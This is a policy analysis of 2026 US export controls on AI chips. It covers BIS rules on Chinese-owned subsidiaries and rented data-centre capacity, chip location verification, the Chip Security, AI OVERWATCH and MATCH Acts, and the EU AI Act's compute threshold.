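Europe's data centres will depend on American-designed chips for years, and US law increasingly governs who may use them there. In 2026 BIS addressed two ways Chinese companies could use restricted chips without importing them. They could buy the chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia, or rent time on someone else's chips.

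### Buying through a subsidiary

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply controlled AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China (including Hong Kong), wherever that company operates. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent, just as it does to supply Tencent itself. The same rule covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, but the dispute is about China.

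The doubt arose after BIS moved this requirement within its regulations, a change that Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) describes. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters began asking whether the older requirement still applied.

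In late May 2026, an unsigned paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to a Reuters report excerpted in OODA Loop's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded on Sunday 31 May. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, and that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered sales to Chinese-owned companies. A spokesperson told Quartz that the guidance clarified rules in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026).

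Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, disagreed. He argued that BIS had not updated its regulations to show what it was enforcing, so "all of this was legal" until the guidance appeared (Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*). Trump administration officials also disagreed among themselves about whether there had been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

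BIS has the better case on the text. The 2023 rule and the Diffusion Rule that absorbed it both required a licence for these sales, so the regulations never permitted them without one. McGuire's account of what happened in practice is more convincing. A seller who relied on the May 2025 announcement would be hard to prosecute, because a conviction requires proof of a wilful violation. BIS also wrote that genuine data-centre operators need not stop using or servicing chips they already had, "until further notice". McGuire took this as an acknowledgement that the sales had happened. BIS would have had little reason to include the statement if no such chips had been delivered, although it is not an admission.

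Nobody has published a count of the AI chips bought by Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) relays a guess of hundreds of thousands from one unnamed South China Morning Post source. A single anonymous guess is not enough to conclude that subsidiaries bought more chips in a year than smugglers took to China in 2024, though they might have if the guess is right. The same article mentions a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but non-Chinese cloud companies building there could also explain that rise.

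The guidance left sellers facing a stricter rule than in 2023. Under the original version, a seller broke the rule only if it knew, in BIS's broad sense of the word, who owned the buyer. Hogan Lovells point out that the requirement has no such condition in its new place, so BIS can fine a seller for an honest mistake. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

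### Renting without an export

A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein. This made sense for a law about goods, because the chip stays where it is and the customer receives only the results.

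In May 2025 BIS told exporters that overseas data centres with more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny", according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*. BIS was concerned that such sites might be used to train models with weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese parties. Renting computing power for ordinary commercial work remained lawful.

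It was unclear whether BIS could regulate the renting of computing power directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many saw as a gap in the bureau's authority, which helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House of Representatives. The bill would let BIS control remote access itself. In November 2026 BIS instead restricted the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows that the operator will rent too much of their computing power to Chinese companies. If an operator starts such a service later, it changes the chips' use, and BIS already regulates a change of use abroad as an in-country transfer.

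The control therefore appears not to reach data centres in the United States, since their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently still rent computing power from an operator in Virginia, though American officials would have full legal power over that operator.

### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after officials released it. The rule runs to 132 pages. BIS used a procedure that let it skip the usual consultation before a rule takes effect, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explained, and it is taking comments until 19 January 2027. In the press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau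 described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that about their own rules. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents, so AI chips appear in the rule as "SI" items.)

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a total of 12,000,000 TPP, a measure BIS also uses to score single chips. The control covers the chips and the computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. A server built outside the United States is not exempt just because it has little American content.

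Operators cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between linked data centres, because BIS counts them together. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The rule also applies to whoever holds the chips when their use changes, even if that company bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

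Operators who were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, and licensing has been so slow that an operator who applied on the first day could still be waiting when the period ends.

BIS will judge applications case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse a Chinese company that wants to own H200s abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of approval if it rents than if it buys. This is reasonable, because an operator can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, while a server is hard to repossess after it is sold.

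Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows to each user, are exempt. BIS argued that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Social media companies and online retailers use AI chips heavily for this purpose, so the exemption could greatly benefit a company like ByteDance.

### How much is 12 million?

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of about 15,831 gives 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers.

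It takes fewer Blackwell chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia rates each chip in its GB200 system at about 10,000 trillion dense operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,000. Each chip in the later GB300 system performs about 15,000 trillion, for a TPP of 60,000. Both systems come as racks of 72 chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 758 | About 95 eight-chip servers |
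| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 racks |
| Blackwell (GB300) | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks |

An operator could thus rent up to four full GB200 racks, or two GB300 racks, to a Chinese customer without a licence. The threshold is fixed, so it will allow fewer chips with each new generation unless BIS raises it.

BIS wrote that it had chosen a level of computing power at which a company can train or run advanced models. Whether 758 H100s are enough depends on what counts as advanced. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and 758 of them could have done that in about five months. The threshold therefore allows a company to train a model that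 was among the best two years ago, but not one at today's frontier.

### A data centre in Frankfurt

Suppose a German company runs a data centre in Frankfurt with 2,000 H100s, and the German subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 600 of them. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan and nobody involved is American, but the US rule still applies because US jurisdiction over advanced chips is worldwide. The EU's control on AI chips does not apply, because the chips never leave Germany.

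The operator first has to find out who ultimately owns the customer, since a company with an address in Munich may have its ultimate parent in Hangzhou. BIS expects "robust due diligence" that covers indirect ownership, and an operator who deliberately avoids asking counts as knowing. Such checks were not entirely new. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described data centres as being on the front lines of national security law. The ownership test also covers companies that few Europeans would think of as Chinese. Nexperia would presumably count, because Wingtech owns it.

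The operator next adds up the chips' TPP. Six hundred H100s come to 9.5 million, so it can go ahead without a licence. If the customer later asks for another 200 at the company's Paris site, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence before it switches on the extra chips, but only if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

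It is less clear how to count two Chinese customers with 400 chips each, because BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A cautious operator would add the two together and apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster list the threshold and the counting method among the main points on which industry should comment.

BIS's summary of the rule mentions no regular report for the German company to file while it stays below the threshold. Above the threshold, the company needs permission from BIS in Washington to serve a customer in Munich from a building in Frankfurt, and Germany's licensing office has no part in the decision. The company should keep records of its checks in any case, because its suppliers will ask for them. A firm that sells it new servers also risks a violation, so that firm needs to know whether the tenants will put the company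 over the threshold.

### Five countries, foundries and the repeal

The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the threshold and applies even to chips that no Chinese customer will use. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions or a lower status under US export law for countries that tolerate evasion.

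The exemption for companies with an American parent requires the exporter to report the sales, and it does not exempt them from the data-centre control. It lets Amazon equip a site in Malaysia without a licence for the destination, while a French or German cloud company building there needs one. The exemption is defensible on security grounds, since American officials have more power over Amazon, but it also gives American cloud companies an advantage in a fast-growing market.

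BIS tightened the checks on foundries too. After the May guidance, McGuire had warned that Chinese-owned subsidiaries might also be ordering their own AI chips from TSMC, because BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the rules against that. Since 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

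A designer with BIS approval avoids the presumption, and one that has applied can count as "authorised" while it waits. That status now lasts only 180 days from the application, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, and it involves quarterly reporting. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, an honest start-up could be left without a foundry willing to make its chips.

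BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, which it had never enforced. Poland and Portugal formally have the same status as before January 2025. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and, more importantly, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which is its only basis for controlling the H100s in Frankfurt.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

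Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects with Chinese tenants "significant but contestable". BIS had told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. Operators who relied on that advice have reason to object if officials now treat their past rentals as violations.

The older headquarters requirement covered chips "for" a Chinese company as well as chips sold to one, so BIS could argue that the chips in a server hall built for a single Chinese tenant were for that tenant from the start. This argument is plausible for a custom-built site but much weaker for a general cloud service with one Chinese customer among hundreds. The distinction affects large possible fines and how to judge Megaspeed's reported orders for Chinese companies.

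### The case for the rule and the trouble with enforcing it

The main argument for the rule is that a chip in Malaysia performs the same calculations for a customer in Beijing as a chip in Beijing would, so a control on shipments alone fails to prevent much of what it was meant to prevent. BIS fears that the models could help to develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, welcomed the rule as closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

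There is a reasonable argument for allowing more renting, however. Rented chips stay outside China, where an operator can monitor how much a customer uses and cut off access in a crisis. Neither safeguard applies to H200 chips delivered to China, which Washington has licensed. A customer who can't rent American chips also has more reason to buy from Huawei. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

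Both sides of that argument assume that somebody knows who the customers are. BIS has no direct view of them and depends on the operator, who sees a company name, a payment and the number of chips in use. A Singaporean firm with Singaporean owners could rent 2,000 chips and pass the access on to a laboratory in Shenzhen. The rule covers this as indirect access, but the operator would first have to discover it, and the firm would have good reason to hide it.

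The site also might not stand out from outside. Ninety-five H100 servers draw just under one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the level at which BIS advised extra scrutiny in 2025. Five Blackwell racks fit in one room. The AI data centres that are easy to find occupy huge buildings, many times larger than the smallest service that needs a licence would require.

The exemption for recommender systems adds another difficulty, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. An operator might notice a difference in how long the chips run or how much data they exchange, but large recommender systems also need training. Customers generally don't let the operator read their code, so in practice the operator would have to rely on what the customer says.

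A company can also stay within the letter of the rule by splitting its orders. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,000 chips and none of the operators needs a licence. Training one model across ten sites would be slow and awkward, and BIS might treat the sites as linked if the customer joined them into one system. Running finished models for millions of users is much easier to divide, because each site can answer its own requests. Without regular reports from operators below the threshold, BIS would have no routine way to see the customer's total.

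## Checking where chips are, and the US defence bill of December 2026

BIS relies mainly on paperwork and occasional visits to learn where exported chips are, and prosecutors say smugglers have got around both. Location verification would add a check over a network that doesn't depend on what the owner reports. By early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a defence bill that would require some form of tracking for AI chips sold abroad. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China and press allies to stop supplying Chinese chip plants.

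### Timing a signed reply

The method needs a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a matching public key. Only a device with the secret key could have produced it, and because the number is new each time, an old reply is useless.
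4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance, since no signal travels faster than light.

The conversion is simple:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which lowers the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit always holds, but the lower one assumes that the signal went by fibre all the way, and some radio links are faster.

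Cables also take indirect routes, and routers and the signing itself add delay. This makes a chip seem farther away than it is, so one that responds in 10 milliseconds is usually much closer than 1,000 kilometres.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in mainland China, because the nearest point of the mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A landmark in Taipei would be much less useful, because the mainland coast is only about 200 kilometres away. To rule out the mainland, a reply would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond, which is hard to achieve even within one city. The method would be almost no help in Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

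A slow reply proves very little, because the network may have been busy. No reply is also ambiguous, because the server may be switched off, broken, kept offline for security, or smuggled to China. But if a thousand servers sold to one company never reply, investigators have a good reason to visit.

The check also relies on the secret key staying inside the chip, since any other device with the key could answer in its place. It locates only the hardware, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur passes even if a customer in Beijing is renting it. Finding out what the chip computes requires other methods.

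### Inspectors and written assurances

Inspectors can check chips in a data centre that has no internet connection, where network checks don't work. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports mandatory location checks, gives this as a reason to allow on-site audits as an alternative to network checks. But visits are expensive and need the host government's consent, and BIS has only 25 enforcement officers abroad. Inspectors also see a customer's premises and equipment, which the customer may want to keep private.

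*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, points out that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced ones. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Even a surprise visit may miss a substitution like the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. An inspector who ran the cryptographic check on site would have had a good chance of noticing, because a dummy could not have signed a challenge.

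The cheapest method is attestation, in which a company declares that it can account for all its chips. It discloses the least to outsiders, but is only as reliable as the company. That may be good enough for Amazon or Microsoft, which keep their chips in their own buildings and have a lot to lose, but a front company with a rented office would readily sign a false declaration.

Network checks cost little per chip once the software exists, and a landmark can repeat them every day. The landmark's operator learns roughly where a customer's chips are and when they are switched on. A cloud company may consider this information commercially sensitive, and some countries restrict its transfer abroad.

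In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need ten more staff, costing $12 million up to 2031, under an earlier version of the tracking requirement. It also expected companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying information on request. Neither figure includes what chipmakers would spend on the tracking itself, because federal accounting rules do not treat the conditions of an export licence as a mandate.

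### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, summarising an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

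Foster has a stake in the debate, but he is also a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He said in 2025 much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. CAIS Action Fund reports that prototypes already run on H100s, and quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

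Nvidia has since built something similar, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia told Reuters at the time that the software located chips using the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it was about as precise as other internet services. That is usually enough to identify the country but rarely the building. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler can leave it out.

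The industry's claim that location checks are "infeasible" is hard to defend, though it is fair to call a mandatory system covering every exported chip "untested". The main unknown is how often such a system would raise false alarms. If one million chips were checked every day and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, BIS would get 1,000 false alarms a day, and its agents already have an average of 26 cases each.

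The trade associations want someone to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. CAIS Action Fund rightly objects that nobody can do this without first deploying it globally. A sensible alternative would be to start in a few countries where the risk of smuggling is high and measure how many alarms are real.

### The fear of back doors

China's internet regulator cited American calls for tracking functions when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025. A signed reply to a challenge does not itself give anyone control over a chip, but the software that produces the reply needs access to the chip's secure functions and will need updates. A Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that this software does nothing else. An American bank required to install Chinese tracking software on its servers would have the same worry.

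The bill's sponsors tried to reassure buyers. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first draft put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until officials had studied them. In June, the Republican congressman Huizenga (2026) offered the House a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which states that nothing in it directs the commerce secretary to require a kill switch (a means of disabling a chip from a distance) or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This wording does not forbid the secretary from requiring either feature.

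Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he proposed that chips without a proper licence should not start up. He now plans a bill that would require an advanced processor to have a verified licence before it could connect. Chinese customers would be hard to convince that such a chip had no kill switch.

The June text covers AI chips exported to any foreign country, so it would seem to apply to the H200s that Washington has licensed for sale to China. Chinese officials held those chips back for months, and this would give them another reason to do so. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China had already condemned the location bill and two related measures in July, when US senators moved to add them to the defence bill.

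### The Chip Security Act

All three measures are in the negotiated text of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill, released on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. These come from the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of that act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

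Huizenga's June text details how the requirements would work, though negotiators could still change it before December. The commerce secretary would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law. Draft regulations would follow within 270 days. Within a year, every covered chip exported, or moved to or within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

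The mechanism could be a regular on-site audit, a company attestation, a timed reply to a landmark server, or something else the secretary finds convincing. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and so could begin with the riskiest places.

Only American companies, their subsidiaries and organisations that the secretary considers reliable could use attestation. American companies would have to keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could therefore vouch for its own data centre in Frankfurt, while a German competitor in the same city would need the secretary's approval to do the same. Without that approval, the competitor would have to accept audits or network checks.

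The rules would cover AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them. Gaming chips, ordinary central processors and chips inside the United States would be exempt. The text neither directs nor forbids the secretary to require physical changes to chips for location checks. The one-year deadline would be easier to meet with checks that run on software or firmware (the low-level software built into a device), because hardware changes would have to wait for a new chip design.

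Successive versions gave the government more time and made some of its duties optional. Rehman compares the first two, and the last column follows Huizenga's text:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
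| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting the stronger mechanisms found suitable | Required | Optional | Optional |

The change to reporting may matter most. A failed check helps investigators only if BIS hears about it, and under the June text the secretary could decide that exporters need not report it. The secretary could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. If it included data centres' tenants, it would help officials spot a customer who rents from many data centres at once.

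Another change ties the tracking requirement to the secretary's recommendations. The March version required exporters to secure their chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text would require this only as far as the secretary's report to Congress supports it, so if the report recommended only audits, the rule would cover only audits. The secretary could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage against foreign chips and conflicted with national security interests, and if other export control powers had failed to deal with the problem.

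The bill could also benefit buyers. The first draft, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. In the June version, the secretary's report would include any recommendations for relaxing controls on countries where chips carry the mechanisms. The prospect of looser controls would give countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where American chips have needed a licence since November, a real incentive to cooperate.

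The rule could shorten the time before anyone notices that chips sold after it takes effect have been smuggled, but it would not recover chips that smugglers have already taken to China. The US government began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and brought charges over its servers only in December 2026.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-level chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that quotes the December text, lists Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the other countries. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence application for the most advanced chips from companies located or registered in these countries.

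BIS already presumes that it will refuse to license Blackwell chips for China, but the administration can change that policy, as it did for the H200. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban would take the decision about Blackwell away from the president until about mid-2028.

By then Blackwell chips will no longer be new. The H200 was well over a year old when Trump approved it for China, so an 18-month ban might end about when Nvidia would most like to sell its remaining Blackwell production there. China would still have gone without the chips in the years they were most useful.

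The bill also caps sales of chips that remain legal. RIA Novosti quotes a provision under which shipments of the relevant chips to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to end users in the United States. BIS set a similar limit in its H200 rule of January 2026. Putting it into law would prevent a later administration from quietly raising it. The cap implies that Congress intends to allow some trade, and Washington still allows H200 sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

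The version first introduced in the House was stricter in at least one respect. It would have ended existing licences to export covered chips to countries of concern, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. It would also have exempted "trusted" American companies that met conditions on security and ownership, and given Congress a role in reviewing the controls. The December text still gives Congress power over exports of advanced chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report.

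They cite Chris McGuire, the former official who disputed BIS's account of its rules in May, as saying that the legislation would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS's November rule controls rented computing power only indirectly, by restricting exports of the hardware. A direct requirement would give the policy a stronger legal basis. Depending on how the department wrote the requirement, it could also cover data centres in the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover.

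### The MATCH Act and ASML

The remaining measure, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, concerns the machines that make chips and is aimed mainly at the Netherlands and Japan. American rules already prevent US toolmakers from selling many products to advanced Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese rules are looser in places. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the measure, argues that Chinese companies have used this gap to import hundreds of older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and make advanced chips with them.

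The original bill would have banned exports of immersion lithography machines, the best DUV type, and of one kind of etching equipment to any buyer in China. It would also have named five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies. Lawmakers later dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools.

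McGuire said negotiators had made the December version milder still, but that it would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The ban would affect ASML because its machines contain American parts, including many of the light sources in its DUV machines, which come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

How much ASML would lose depends on which tools are on the list. China accounted for about 36% of its sales in 2024, but that figure includes simpler machines and servicing. The obvious targets are the immersion models that ASML still sells to Chinese customers under Dutch licence. ASML could keep selling the simpler DUV machines if the final list stays close to the original bill, which focused on immersion machines.

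A ban on servicing could do more damage, to ASML's customers and to its reputation. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post and others, says the bill presses allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese chip plants. FDD Action claims that without maintenance, the machines Huawei depends on could become obsolete within a few years. This is plausible, but "a few years" is an advocate's estimate. Chinese engineers would have a strong incentive to learn to do the repairs themselves, and they could take parts from some machines to keep others running.

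The Dutch government could satisfy Washington without passing a new law on sales. ASML already needs the government's permission to export immersion machines, so officials could start refusing every application for China. The bill would press allies to adopt this kind of policy, according to PolicyRisk's *MATCH Act*. ASML might challenge a blanket refusal in court. Restricting servicing would be harder, because engineers in China do much of the work, which needs no Dutch licence unless it involves controlled parts or software.

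If the Dutch government refused, the United States could apply its own rule to the same machines, as it did to two ASML models in 2023. Refusing would probably not save the sales, because US officials would then control them and the Netherlands would lose its say over exceptions. Licensing is a national power, so the Dutch government would face this choice largely alone, even if the EU objected.

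### How far the bill had got

The Business Times reports that Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill. This time the opposition failed. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill on 16 June 2026, and the House passed its own on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). In mid-July, senators were planning to add all three chip measures, but their inclusion was far from certain (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

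Support for the measures grew after it emerged that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures just before Huang's hearing on 3 December. His approval cleared the way for them to go into the final text.

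On 9 December the bill was due before the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. Both chambers then had to pass it, which The Business Times expected within days. It also needed President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. If he signs it before the end of the year and the deadlines match those of the June text, the Commerce Department will have until late July 2027 to choose its tracking methods and until December 2027 to make them compulsory.

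## Using chip controls to monitor AI development

Export licences and ownership checks are meant to keep chips from particular buyers. The records they produce could also help governments oversee AI development, because nobody can train a large model without chips. A government worried about a dangerous training run would need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divides checks on exported chips into the same three categories, and suggests that methods developed for export controls could later help to monitor international agreements on AI.

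### What existing law reveals

| Question | Law that gives a partial answer | What officials still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | US export controls | Chips in the United States, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips |
| Who is using them? | The US rule of November 2026 on data centres | Customers without a Chinese parent, and most customers of operators below the threshold |
| What are they computing? | The EU's AI Act | Anything except large training runs that developers report |

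A US export licence lists a destination and a user, but most sales to EU companies don't need a licence, so the seller may have the only record. The tracking rules in the December defence bill would add checks on chips sold abroad, such as measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a server.

The November rule makes data-centre operators find out who ultimately owns their customers, because they need a licence to supply a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP. Operators keep this information in their own files unless BIS asks for it. The rule gives them no reason to ask what a Brazilian or French customer is doing.

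Supply monitoring under the European Chips Act does not answer any of the three questions. Officials use it to track factories, delivery times, prices and dependence on foreign suppliers. If a company in Frankfurt installs 2,000 H100s, the Commission may learn that European demand for imported chips has risen, but not who rents those chips or which models are trained on them. The supply-chain platform proposed in 2026 would not change this, because it is meant to predict shortages. The AI Act is the only European law that applies to the computing itself.

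### The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations

The AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems by risk and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train such a model, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public safety, and report serious incidents.

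The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. Companies reserve chips for large runs well in advance, so the duty can begin before training does. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

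Developers can estimate the total from their hardware:

Training operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

An operator serving a Chinese customer needs an American licence at 758 H100s. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice, 758 of them together perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second. They would take about 33.3 million seconds, or 386 days, to perform 10^25 operations. One of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, with 100,000 such chips, would need about three days.

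The American threshold, TPP, therefore measures how fast a group of chips can work, while the AI Act's threshold measures how much computation went into one model. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, so the 758 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 193 days if they used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. Their TPP would stay the same, because the American formula multiplies speed by bit length.

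The duties have applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, examine a model, order its withdrawal and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

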